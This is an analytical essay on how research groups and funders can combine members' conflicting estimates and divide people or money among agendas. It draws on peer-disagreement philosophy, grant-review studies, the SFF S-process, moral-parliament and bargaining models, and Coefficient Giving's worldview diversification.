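A research group would struggle to find good test questions. Whether an agenda can work may stay unknown for a decade, and members who are good at predicting next year's results may not be much better at judging it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk, even the best short-term question would barely have narrowed the gap between the two sides. If research camps are like those two sides, it will take a long time to tell them apart by their short-term records.

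Weighting by expertise has a different problem, which is that the people who know an agenda best often chose to work on it because they already thought it would succeed. In Krieger and Nanda (2021), *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?*, scientists at a large drug company who rated themselves expert on a proposed project scored it slightly higher than others did, and gave it about $5 to $8 more when dividing a hypothetical $100 among four projects. The experts may have seen merits that others missed, or they may have favored their own field. A group can't easily tell which, so equal weights are a reasonable default. Robert Clemen's 1989 review of research on combining forecasts found that simple averages often did about as well as more elaborate methods.

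### What the average leaves out

An equally weighted average gives every member's estimate the same weight, even when several members rely on the same evidence. All nine members of camp 1 may rely on one influential paper, or several of them may be copying a senior colleague, while the three members of camp 2 have each run a separate experiment. The average still gives camp 1 three times as much weight as camp 2.

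When members have independent evidence, averaging their estimates gives that evidence too little weight. Suppose two researchers both start at 0.5 for an agenda, and each privately finds a result that is four times as likely if the agenda can work as if it can't. Each moves to 0.8, so the average is 0.8. But someone who had seen both results would have odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Geometric pooling also gives 0.8, because neither formula accounts for the reasons behind the estimates. It is therefore better for members to share their evidence before pooling their estimates. In a deep disagreement they have already done this, and averaging mostly combines their different judgements of the same evidence.

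Averaging also makes a divided group look the same as a lukewarm one. With six members in each camp, the pooled ceilings for A and B are both 0.3, just as they would be if all twelve members thought each agenda had a ceiling of 0.3. The best split is six and six in both cases. But if one camp in the divided group is right, a small experiment that showed which one would leave the group with an agenda whose ceiling is 0.5. The lukewarm group has less reason to expect an experiment to reveal such an agenda, and it has no enthusiasts to do the work.

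The difference directly affects the choice if the group can back only one agenda. Suppose everyone gives a third agenda, C, a ceiling of 0.32. C has the highest average, so the group picks it, even though every member thinks either A or B is much better. That may be a fair compromise once, but a group that chose every project this way would end up with projects that none of its members were excited about.

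### When members also want different things

The twelve researchers share their values, which makes linear pooling safer than usual. The pooled chance of success for any split is the average of the members' figures, so if they all think one split is better than another, that split also has the higher pooled chance.

This guarantee disappears if people differ in both beliefs and values. For example, two scientists with rival theories might be considering a public test. Each cares only about whose theory wins, valuing a win at +1 and a defeat at −1, and each is 90% sure of winning. Running the test lowers the total value for each by 0.1, whoever wins. Each expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7, so both want the test. If the group averages their beliefs and values separately, it gives each theory a 50% chance of winning and values either result at zero, because one scientist's gain cancels the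 other's loss. Only the 0.1 loss from running the test remains, so by these averages the group should refuse a test that both members want.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that no method of combining beliefs and values separately, whether by simple averaging or otherwise, can always respect unanimous preferences unless it makes one member a dictator. Philippe Mongin reached a similar result in 1995 without assuming that the group combines the two separately. He required only that the group's choices fit some set of probabilities and values, and that the group respect unanimous preferences. If the members differ enough in both beliefs and values, the group can meet these requirements only by copying one member. Under a stricter unanimity requirement, even copying one member does not work.

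Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler offered a partial solution in 2004 by questioning whether a group should always respect unanimity. The two scientists agree on the test only because they hold contradictory beliefs about who will win, and at least one of them must be badly mistaken. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when the members also agree on the relevant probabilities. They proved that the group's probabilities must then be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, and its values a weighted sum of their values. The result supports linear pooling but doesn't determine the weights. Under this rule, the group will also sometimes forbid something every member wants, which is hard to enforce among colleagues.

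A research group should find out whether its members disagree about facts or values before averaging their estimates. Two members may support the same agenda for incompatible reasons, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

### Should members move towards each other?

Pooling members' estimates gives the group a shared estimate to act on, but it doesn't settle what each member should believe. Philosophers have debated that question as the problem of peer disagreement, where a peer is someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the evidence.

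In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and they have been equally reliable in the past. Christensen argues that each should become about equally confident in the two answers, because neither has any reason to favour an answer just because it is their own.

Adam Elga defended a general version, the equal weight view. Before hearing a colleague's answer, you can estimate how likely you are to be the one who is right if the two of you disagree. For a peer, that probability is one half, and Elga argues that you should keep to it once you disagree. If you favoured your own answer each time, you could count yourself right in most of a long series of disagreements and conclude that you were the better judge without ever checking who was right.

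Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2, and one person correctly arrives at 0.2 while a peer arrives at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end at 0.5, which fits the evidence less well than the first person's estimate did. Kelly accepts that a peer's opinion is evidence too, but thinks it should be added to the original evidence, not replace it. Someone who has reasoned well may then stay fairly close to their original estimate. But someone who has reasoned badly usually feels just as entitled to do so, which is why Christensen wants people to judge a colleague's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute.

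Elga's view demands less in practice than it seems to, because it applies only to people who regard each other as peers. People who disagree about abortion, Elga points out, usually also disagree about many connected moral and factual questions, so neither regards the other as a peer on the subject. Research camps often disagree this broadly too. If I think a colleague is wrong about what neural networks contain and about how much time remains, I may not expect that colleague to be right half the time when we disagree about interpretability. But this is also a convenient way to dismiss anyone who disagrees with me about enough things.

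A group can divide its work without resolving this debate. Members can keep their own estimates and still agree to assign people based on the pooled ones, much as Kitcher's chemists could pursue a theory they did not believe. Keeping their own estimates may even work better, since a supporter of B who has been persuaded to lower their estimate to the average has less reason to keep working on B.

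### What happens to projects that divide reviewers?

Funding committees often average their members' opinions. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life sciences research, reviewers score each proposal from 1 to 9. The agency then funds proposals in order of average score until the money runs out, departing from that order only about 5% of the time.

Many scientists would not choose projects by average score alone. In *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023), biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants ranked sets of four projects, each with a real abstract and randomly assigned reviewer scores. On average they preferred projects that divided the reviewers, and would accept an average score 0.1 points worse for one extra point of variance. The preference was stronger among researchers close to the project's field. In a separate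 experiment, participants dropped divisive projects when their budget shrank but did not noticeably add them when it grew.

Carson and colleagues estimate that using the closer experts' preferences would change about 10% of funding decisions, while using everyone's would change about 5%. So even scientists who like disagreement mostly follow the average. The experiment only measured what they would fund, so it can't show whether divisive projects turn out better.

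*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) studies ARPA-E, a US government agency for high-risk energy research. Outside experts score each proposal, but a programme director can overrule the scores when deciding which proposals to recommend, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. Programme directors serve for about three years, so they have little career reason to avoid risky projects.

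The data cover 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. Directors selected 31% of them. Goldstein and Kearney measured how often directors departed from the scores by working out which proposals would have won if each programme had funded the same number strictly by average score. Of 165 finished projects, 55% would not have been funded under that rule. Goldstein and Kearney call these projects "promoted".

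Directors took the reviewers' scores into account. An extra point in the average score, on a scale of 1 to 5, was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of selection. Among proposals with the same average, those with more disagreement did better. An extra point in the highest score was associated with a 16-percentage-point higher chance, while the lowest score made no clear difference once the highest was taken into account. A proposal could therefore be selected despite a very low score from one reviewer if another rated it very highly.

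The evidence links selection more firmly to champions than to disagreement itself. When Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, the effect of disagreement was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of a high top score became stronger. They can't tell whether champions caused the selections, because directors might have liked the same features that impressed the champion, or wanted a different technical approach to balance a programme.

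The promoted projects did about as well as the others on early measures of output, after adjusting for the programme, the type of organisation and the size of the award.

| Output by the end of the study | Share of all finished projects | Difference for promoted projects, in percentage points (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 (7.6) |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 (11.6) |
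| Market engagement, such as private funding | 32% | +3.1 (8.5) |
| Any of these | 75% | +4.2 (7.1) |

These figures are imprecise. Allowing for about two standard errors either way, promoted projects could have been anywhere from 20 points less likely to 10 points more likely to produce a publication. Projects with a low minimum score did produce fewer patent applications, by 14 points, which might mean that the critics had noticed a real problem. But that was one of fifteen comparisons, and one or two would probably look notable by chance.

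More importantly, nobody knows what the rejected proposals would have produced, so the directors may have passed over better projects to fund the ones they liked. A few years of papers and patents are also a poor measure of progress toward ARPA-E's aim of transforming energy technology, which might depend on what a handful of projects achieve decades later.

Krieger and Nanda's study of the drug company examines a different kind of disagreement, between a single reviewer's own judgments. The company ran an internal competition for transformative ideas, and twelve teams pitched their projects online in August 2020. Employees in the audience scored each project from 1 to 5 on its transformational potential, breadth, feasibility, timescale and team, producing 503 evaluations across 141 session attendances. After a session of four projects, 61 participants divided a hypothetical $100 among the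 projects while looking at their own overall scores.

The projects' average scores ranged only from 3.3 to 4.0, but in half of the evaluations a project's best and worst attributes were at least two points apart. Participants gave less money to uneven projects than to balanced ones with the same overall score. The projects that lost money this way usually had high potential but doubtful feasibility or a long timescale. Someone who gave a project 5 for transformational potential and 1 for timescale allocated it about $9.50 less than its overall score would predict, when the average allocation was $25. The company had told participants to give transformational potential three times the weight of timescale. A later version of the study, *Scoring and Funding Breakthrough Ideas* (Krieger, Nanda and colleagues, 2022), describes the same pattern as giving execution more weight than the company wanted.

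Krieger and Nanda's study shows that a committee's members can be cautious even before the committee averages anything. Letting individuals decide will therefore favour bold projects only if those individuals are willing to back them, as ARPA-E's directors were hired to do. The study doesn't measure disagreement between reviewers, who may all agree that a project is brilliant but barely feasible. The money was also hypothetical, and more than half the audience skipped the last step. Krieger and Nanda have no data on how any project turned out, so the participants' caution may have been sensible.

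Relying on champions also has a statistical drawback. If reviewers make random errors, the highest of several scores is more likely to be wrong than their average, and a proposal with seven reviewers is more likely to get a 5 by chance than one with two. A group that funds whatever someone loves will fund more unusual projects but also make more mistakes. Those mistakes matter less when a failed project only wastes money than when it could do harm.

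### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which organises grants for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and other funders, supports champions through an algorithm it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". Evaluators known as recommenders study the applications, and the algorithm combines their judgements as follows.

1. Each recommender gives every application a marginal value function. This states how valuable the next dollar would be, depending on how many dollars the application already has.
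2. The funder gives each recommender a similar function, which states how valuable it is to let that person direct the next dollar.
3. The recommenders take turns in a simulation. On each turn, a recommender's money goes to the application where that recommender thinks the next dollar is worth most, counting what others have already given.
4. The recommenders discuss the results, vote on which applications to talk about, revise their functions and run the simulation again. The funder can adjust the final amounts.

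A hypothetical example shows how this differs from averaging. Ruth and Sam each have $30,000 to give in steps of $10,000. Ruth values the first step for project X at 10, the second at 8 and the third at 6, and sees no value in project Y. Sam values the steps for Y at the same 10, 8 and 6, and sees no value in X. Both value every step for project Z at 7.

Ruth gives her first two steps to X and her last to Z. Sam gives two steps to Y and one to Z, so each project gets $20,000. If the group averaged the two functions instead, the first step would be worth 5 for X, 5 for Y and 7 for Z, and all $60,000 would go to Z.

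X gets money because Ruth's turn depends only on Ruth's values. Sam can try to change Ruth's mind but can't take the money back. Ruth gains nothing by multiplying every value by ten, since only the comparison between projects matters on each turn. Ruth could still gain by understating Z, because if Sam then paid for Z, Ruth would have more left for X. The discussions may discourage this, but the algorithm does not prevent it.

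The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that its grants do not represent the group's average opinion. In the 2023 round, recommenders could publicly disendorse a grant, and none did.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the latest round with published results. Of the twelve recommenders, six worked in the main track, three in a freedom track and three in a fairness track. Together they recommended $34.33 million, well above the expected $10 million to $20 million. About $29 million went to work on AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

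The round also included a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant that used an average of everyone's functions. It directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. Some organisations depended on it heavily, and others got nothing from it.

| Organisation | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Synthetic mean | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
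| PIBBSS, which studies intelligent behaviour across natural and artificial systems | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

A few enthusiasts seem to have made the difference for MIRI and PIBBSS, while FAR AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI seem to have had broad support. This can't be confirmed from the figures, because each track combines several people. An organisation may also have received zero from the synthetic mean only because others had already given it enough. Most of the money for all four was pledged to match other people's donations.

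Because the functions describe the value of every further dollar, the Survival and Flourishing Fund could reuse them to advise other donors. It reran the simulation with larger budgets and published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would get $220,000 more if the budget grew by $5 million and $1.21 million more if it grew by $15 million.

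A research group could run the S-process with people instead of dollars. If each of the twelve researchers took one turn to place one person, camp 1 would place people on A until A had six more than B, and then prefer B. If all nine members of camp 1 went first, A would get seven people and B five, the same split that averaging gave. Any other order would give nine and three or eight and four, which is close to dividing the group in proportion to the size of each camp. So in nearly every order, averaging gives the minority's agenda more people than the S-process does. The S-process protects a minority better when something like project Z, which everyone likes fairly well, would otherwise take all the money.

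## Should each view control its own share of the group?

Under the S-process, a recommender who strongly favors a project can fund it even if the others disagree. A research group could go further and let each camp control a share of its people. Most of the theory for this comes from ethics, where philosophers have asked what one person should do when unsure which moral theory is true.

### The moral parliament

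The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and published a short version in 2009, which *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* calls under-specified. Newberry and Ord (2021) specified more of the procedure in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

The uncertain person imagines a parliament where every moral theory they take seriously has delegates in proportion to their credence in it. A theory with a credence of 0.3 gets 30 of 100 seats. The delegates bargain before they vote. They can trade a vote on one question for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote under proportional chances voting, a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

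The lottery is meant to protect minorities. If the option with the most votes always won, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. Under the lottery, every vote changes the odds, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to keep an option it dreads out of the draw.

In Newberry and Ord's example, a diner called Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has a credence of 0.4 that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie, and 0.3 that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, which favours the linguine. She also has a credence of 0.1 that all animals count, including clams, and 0.2 that eating pork is forbidden. She would choose the pie if she followed the most probable theory. She would choose the linguine if she wanted the dish most likely to be permissible, since it has a 0.5 probability of being so. The parliament would probably settle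 on the curry, which is few delegates' first choice but which none of them strongly objects to, whereas 60 of the 100 strongly object to the pie.

A lottery can also pick an option that hardly anyone supports. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. They accept that members of a real parliament would notice the deception, at least over time, but someone imagining a parliament can stipulate that the delegates don't know. Most voting systems also give people some reason to misreport their preferences, and Newberry and Ord suggest handling this dishonesty in the same way.

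They admit other problems that are harder to assume away. Suppose a third of the delegates rank three options X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Then two-thirds prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X, so whichever option the parliament picks, two-thirds of the delegates would prefer another. If the parliament votes on decisions one at a time, delegates also can't give way on a minor matter in return for a major one, so it may make a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. A single vote on all the decisions together would fix that, but nobody could work out the result. Political theorists have also never agreed on what an ideal parliament looks like, so there is no accepted design to copy.

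### Delegates and colleagues

A research group could hold a parliament of its actual members, but they would know the rules. If the plan with the most votes wins, the nine members of camp 1 can vote for their favourite split, nine people on A and three on B, and camp 2 has nothing to bargain with. To give camp 2 any leverage, the group would have to actually hold the lottery and accept the result even when a plan with three supporters wins.

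Another difference is that an individual's delegates reflect how probable that person finds each theory, while a group's delegates reflect how many members hold each view. Those numbers may depend more on past hiring than on the evidence.

Unlike imaginary delegates, however, colleagues can refuse to work on an agenda they think is hopeless, or leave and take their skills with them. They may also have a claim to be treated fairly, which a moral theory presumably does not.

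### Shares, bargains and contracts

A simpler approach is to divide the resources instead of voting. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, starts with a donor, Jane, who is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Under proportional shares, each theory determines how to spend a share of her money equal to her credence in it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant find this intuitive for donations, but they also show where it fails.

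In one example, Jane finds two theories equally plausible: one says creating happy people is very good, and the other says creating anyone is gravely wrong. If each theory controls half her money, half goes to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, and the two donations cancel out. Yet both theories rank funding malaria nets above achieving nothing.

Their solution, the Moral Marketplace Theory, gives each theory a representative who owns a proportional share. Representatives can spend their shares alone or make contracts with each other, and nobody has to accept a deal that they consider worse than acting alone. If several deals would help both sides, the representatives choose the one that maximises

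(u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2).

Here u1 and u2 are the values of the deal to the two sides, and d1 and d2 are the values of the fallback, which is what happens if they fail to agree. This is the Nash bargaining solution. It favours even gains, since 4 × 4 is more than 2 × 6. Neither side can gain by claiming that the stakes are a thousand times higher, because that multiplies every product by the same number and leaves their ranking unchanged. For the same reason, the two sides don't need a common scale of value.

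Let f, c and m be the fractions of Jane's money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the two theories the values

10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

If the two representatives don't agree, half the money goes to fertility and half to contraception, which is worth zero to both. Spending everything on nets is worth 3 to each, and the product, 3 × 3 = 9, is the highest available, so both agree to spend their shares on nets.

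Some choices can't be divided. For these, a lottery gives each representative a chance of deciding equal to the credence in their theory, and they can make contracts before the draw. Suppose a quarry is flooding, with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. A rescuer can save all the giraffes, save all the canaries, or leave both shafts alone, which saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Splitting the effort between the shafts kills every animal. On one theory all the animals count equally, and on the other a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. If the two theories have equal credence, the lottery is a coin toss between the two rescues, with an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Leaving both shafts alone is worth 18 and 9, so both representatives agree to that before the draw.

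If no deal is possible, the rescuer could either actually hold the lottery or take the option most likely to win it. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave this open. One of them finds randomising plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* extends the trading to different kinds of resources and different times. In one example, a person has 100 units to spend now and 100 later, and is equally torn between two theories. One theory most values something available only now, and the other something available only later. Each theory's representative reaches a value of 750 if they split both budgets evenly, but 1,100 if one takes all the present units and the other takes all the future ones. A research camp could similarly trade this year's computing budget for two of next year's hires.

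### What the rules give the twelve researchers

With six members in each camp, proportional control puts six people on each agenda, and each camp estimates the chance of success at 0.501. If the camps instead tossed a coin and adopted the winner's preferred plan, each camp would estimate the chance of success at 0.526 if it won and 0.390 if it lost, for an average of 0.458. Both camps should therefore prefer proportional control. This result depends on the early recruits to an agenda being the most useful, and it can fail if an agenda needs a critical mass of people.

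The rules disagree more when camp 1 has nine members and camp 2 has three. The table includes a version of Nash bargaining weighted by camp size, which maximises

(u1 − d1)^0.75 × (u2 − d2)^0.25.

With a fallback of zero, no agreement means no research at all, as might happen if a funder would support only a united group.

| Rule | People on A and B | Chance by camp 1's estimates | Chance by camp 2's estimates |
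| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 9 and 3 | 0.526 | 0.390 |
| Proportional control | 9 and 3 | 0.526 | 0.390 |
| Lottery weighted by camp size, no deal | 9 and 3, or 3 and 9 | 0.492 | 0.424 |
| Nash bargaining weighted by camp size, fallback of zero | 7 and 5 | 0.516 | 0.476 |
| Nash bargaining with equal weights, fallback of zero | 6 and 6 | 0.501 | 0.501 |

Majority vote and proportional control give the same split only because camp 1's favourite split matches the sizes of the camps. If the camps had seven and five members, the majority could still vote for a split of nine and three, but proportional control would give seven and five.

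A camp that controls its own share also doesn't have to put all of it into its own agenda. If camp 1 had eleven members and the other camp had one, camp 1 would choose to put two of its people on B, because it estimates that they would add more there.

Weighted bargaining gives B two more people than proportional control does, mainly because returns diminish. Moving from nine and three to seven and five lowers camp 1's estimate by about 2% and raises camp 2's by about 22%. The bargain multiplies the camps' weighted estimates, so percentage changes matter, and camp 1's triple weight is far too small to offset the difference. If each person added the same amount, and neither camp saw any hope in the other's agenda, the weighted bargain would also be nine and three.

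Lloyd objects to this feature of Nash bargaining. In Lloyd's example, a donor has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours future generations. If the first theory is averse to risk and the second is not, bargaining with a lottery as the fallback gives global health only half the money, because the first theory's representative accepts less to avoid the chance of getting nothing. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should cost it money. The objection is weaker for the twelve researchers, because their returns diminish as a result of how the research works, which both camps accept. The last two people on A are less useful than the fourth and fifth on B would be if camp 2 is right.

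The fallback matters just as much. If it is a lottery between the two camps' plans, weighted bargaining still gives seven and five. If it is proportional control, as in the Moral Marketplace Theory, the result is nine and three, because camp 1 already has its favourite split and will refuse any change. Real colleagues have to ask what would happen if their talks broke down. If the camps could separate and each keep its own people and money, camp 1 has no selfish reason to offer more than nine and three. But if losing three colleagues would endanger the whole group's funding, camp 2 has a much stronger bargaining position.

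### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has described its approach as worldview diversification since 2016.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* sets out the funder's current policy of dividing resources among four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an "animal-inclusive" view that extends moral concern to other species. Each combines moral assumptions with factual ones about how change happens. The funder generally bases each worldview's share on how credible it finds that worldview overall, without comparing their results on a single scale. It has no precise formula, and it accepts that it won't maximise its impact by any one standard.

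It also gives a reason that doesn't depend on moral uncertainty. Each worldview offers a limited number of excellent opportunities, so a funder that backed only one worldview would end up paying for weak projects within it while strong projects in the others went unfunded. Kitcher used the same argument from diminishing returns to divide the chemists.

Within global health, the funder acts much more as if it were maximising a single quantity. In July 2026 it raised its commitment for the year to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, as it announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). It did this mainly to bring its minimum standard for the good done per dollar closer to GiveWell's. If one standard were higher than the other, moving money towards it would do more good for the same total spending.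 The GiveWell grants are also safer than most of the funder's others, and its two leaders disagree about whether this makes them a modest form of worldview diversification.

The amounts can change quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its giving to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. One reason was that the head of this work had come to expect transformative AI sooner, which is a change in a factual belief. The funder has also set up a team to plan for one factual hypothesis, that such AI will arrive within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates.

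But giving to global health is growing across the whole portfolio too, according to *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026). An organisation whose budget is growing this fast can give one worldview more without giving another less. A group of twelve researchers can't do the same, because anyone who joins A is unavailable to B.

### Turning worldviews into an allocation

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a tool that carries out the whole procedure for charitable donations.

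1. The user scores each worldview from 0 to 1 on how much it values different things, such as benefits to humans or to fish, benefits to people alive now or in the future, and avoiding risk.
2. The user describes each project by where its benefits go, how large they would be if it succeeded, and how likely it is to succeed, fail or backfire.
3. The tool combines these scores into a value for each project under each worldview.
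4. The user gives each worldview delegates in proportion to credence and picks a voting or bargaining rule, which produces an allocation.

For example, suppose 90% of a project's benefits go to humans and 10% to birds and mammals. Under a worldview in which humans score 1 and other animals score 0.5, 95% of those benefits would count. If other animals score zero, 90% would count. The tool then adjusts for the project's size and risks.

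Rethink Priorities used a 2019 survey to model the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, as a group of delegates. About two-thirds of them were utilitarians of various kinds. The delegates stayed the same throughout, but the allocation changed with the rule used to divide the money. Following the single most popular worldview favoured work on global catastrophic risks. Maximising the average value across worldviews, weighted by credence, sent the money to shrimp welfare and AI projects. Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare, and approval voting spread the money more widely. Nash bargaining and proportional shares gave similar results and spread it the most.

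Factual assumptions mattered at least as much as moral ones. One hypothetical project, which aimed to raise public awareness of existential threats, did poorly until Rethink Priorities assumed its scale was ten times larger. It then became a favourite under both Nash bargaining and maximising average value, though not under approval voting. The team also found it hard to agree on the numbers, even for a tool meant mainly for teaching.

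A research group that copied this tool would run into trouble at the second step, where every worldview uses the same description of each project. The delegates disagree about what matters but agree about what a project would achieve. Camps 1 and 2 agree about what matters, but each would need its own description of agendas A and B because they disagree about what those agendas would achieve.

### Does the argument work for factual disagreement?

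The main reason to share control among moral theories is that they may have no common scale. Nobody knows how many spared animals under one theory are worth one broken promise under another. The twelve researchers don't have this difficulty because both camps want to solve the same problem and measure a plan by its chance of solving it.

A single researcher who was unsure which camp was right could therefore maximise expected value, the probability-weighted average result. With a credence of 0.75 in camp 1's estimates, that researcher would choose seven and five, the same split that averaging gave the group. Proportional shares would give nine and three, which lowers the chance of success from 0.506 to 0.492. If every added person were equally useful, proportional shares would be a bigger mistake, because the best plan would put all twelve people on A and proportional shares would still send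 three to the worse agenda.

Lloyd accepts that proportional splitting looks like a bias when the uncertainty is about facts. For example, investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks.

Lloyd gives reasons to treat moral uncertainty differently. One is the missing common scale. Another is that a gambler who bets on many rolls of a die can expect good and bad luck to even out, whereas someone who acts on a false moral theory will be wrong in every similar case. Agendas are like moral theories in the second respect. If agenda A rests on a false assumption, the work of all nine people on it will fail, year after year. That is a reason to be wary of committing everything to A, but it doesn't make the camps' estimates impossible to compare.

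The argument for worldview diversification has the same limit. In its original 2016 version, Coefficient Giving imagined people agreeing on common principles without knowing which worldview they would hold, and thought they would choose to diversify. But it applied this argument to worldviews that represent different fundamental values, "not just different opinions" that perfect information would settle. A dispute about tractability is a difference of opinion in this sense, so the argument does not cover it.

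Unlike one uncertain person, however, a group has no single set of probabilities with which to maximise expected value, because its members disagree about them. The group could average their probabilities, but it would have to agree on weights, and every choice of weights favours somebody. There is a right answer about the ceilings, but the group has no neutral way to find it before the work is done. Until then, its members are in much the same position as people who disagree about values.

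The group also has to keep its members. The three people in camp 2 think a split of nine and three has only a 0.390 chance of success, and they may do better work, or stay longer, under a procedure they consider fair.

This is a good argument for agreeing on a procedure, but a weaker one for proportional shares. Members could also agree in advance to average their estimates, which would give a better allocation as judged by those averages. Proportional control is more practical in one respect, because nobody has to agree on any numbers. That seems most valuable when trust is low or the dispute mixes facts with values. When members share values and are willing to state their estimates honestly, averaging looks better.

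### Objections to sharing control

The result can depend on how the group counts views. If each camp gets an equal voice in the Nash bargain, nine against three leads to six people on each agenda. But if camp 1 declares itself two factions with identical estimates, there are three equal voices and the result becomes seven and five, even though nobody's opinion of the agendas has changed.

A group can avoid this by counting people instead of views. Newberry and Ord make a similar point about their parliament, where 90 utilitarian delegates have the same power whether they represent one variety of utilitarianism or ten. But whoever does the hiring can then increase their own view's share by recruiting people who agree with them. Fixing the shares until an agreed review date would at least stop each new hire from becoming a fight over control.

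Members may also exaggerate how many people their agenda needs. Suppose the camps have nine and three members and bargain with a fallback of zero. If everyone is honest, camp 2 gets five people on B. If camp 2 falsely claims that B achieves nothing with fewer than six people, and camp 1 believes it, the bargain puts six people on each agenda. By camp 2's real estimates, the lie raises the chance of success from 0.476 to 0.501.

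Proportional control removes a camp's temptation to misstate its views, because its share doesn't depend on what it says about the agendas. But if the group sets shares by stated credences instead of by headcount, a researcher who leans only slightly towards A could move more people to A by claiming to be certain.

Fixed shares also waste chances to trade. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that separate budgets imply inconsistent relative values, so some other allocation would be better by every worldview's standards. Suppose two camps in a research group each control six people and six units of computing time. Camp 1's agenda values a unit of computing three times as much as a person, and camp 2's values a person three times as much as a unit of computing. Both camps gain if camp 1 gives camp 2 two people in exchange for two units of computing.

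The natural reply is to let the camps trade, as Kaczmarek and colleagues and Lloyd do. How much they gain depends on which decisions they negotiate together. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case from Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt in which a person faces two choices, each of which matters greatly to one theory and only slightly to the other. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, they deadlock and a coin toss settles each one. If they bargain over both at once, each theory prevails on the choice that matters most to it. Critics object that any decision about how much to bundle is arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person should bundle whatever they can decide at one time. For a research group, this might mean assigning people, dividing computing and planning hiring in one yearly negotiation.

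For a factual dispute, the most important objection is that shares may never change as evidence arrives. A camp could keep its people on B long after B had failed. Lloyd argues that shares within a single mind should follow the person's current credences and evidence, even when this overrides earlier contracts, because nobody should be ruled by the "dead hand" of their past beliefs. In a group, shares would change as members changed their minds. But a camp would then have a reason to hide its agenda's failure, because admitting it would mean losing people.

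The camps could deal with this by agreeing beforehand which results will move people from one agenda to another. Lloyd allows contracts that take effect only if a stated event occurs, and shows why both sides might give something up for evidence. Suppose the representatives of two theories have settled on a compromise worth 900 to each, and each would get 1,000 with full control. An infallible oracle then offers to reveal which theory is true, with full control going to the winner. Each representative is certain of winning, so each will give up as much as 100 to hear the answer.

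The same reasoning works for two camps of six. They currently put six people on each agenda, for a 0.501 chance of success. Suppose one researcher could run a test that would show which camp is right about the ceilings. The other eleven would then follow that camp's estimates. Their best split would be eight people on that camp's agenda and three on the other, for a 0.514 chance. If each camp is sure that the test will prove it right, both will agree to give up one researcher for the test. They won't agree to give up two, because the best split of the remaining ten gives a chance of just under 0.500.

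## How many agendas should a group back at once?

Investors also spread their money, but usually for a different reason than a research group does. Suppose an investor has $100 and can choose between two shares, each equally likely to double in value or become worthless. The investor ends up with $100 on average whether they buy one share or both. Splitting the money only makes the extreme results less likely, so an investor who dislikes risk will split it, but a risk-neutral investor, who cares only about the average, has no reason to.

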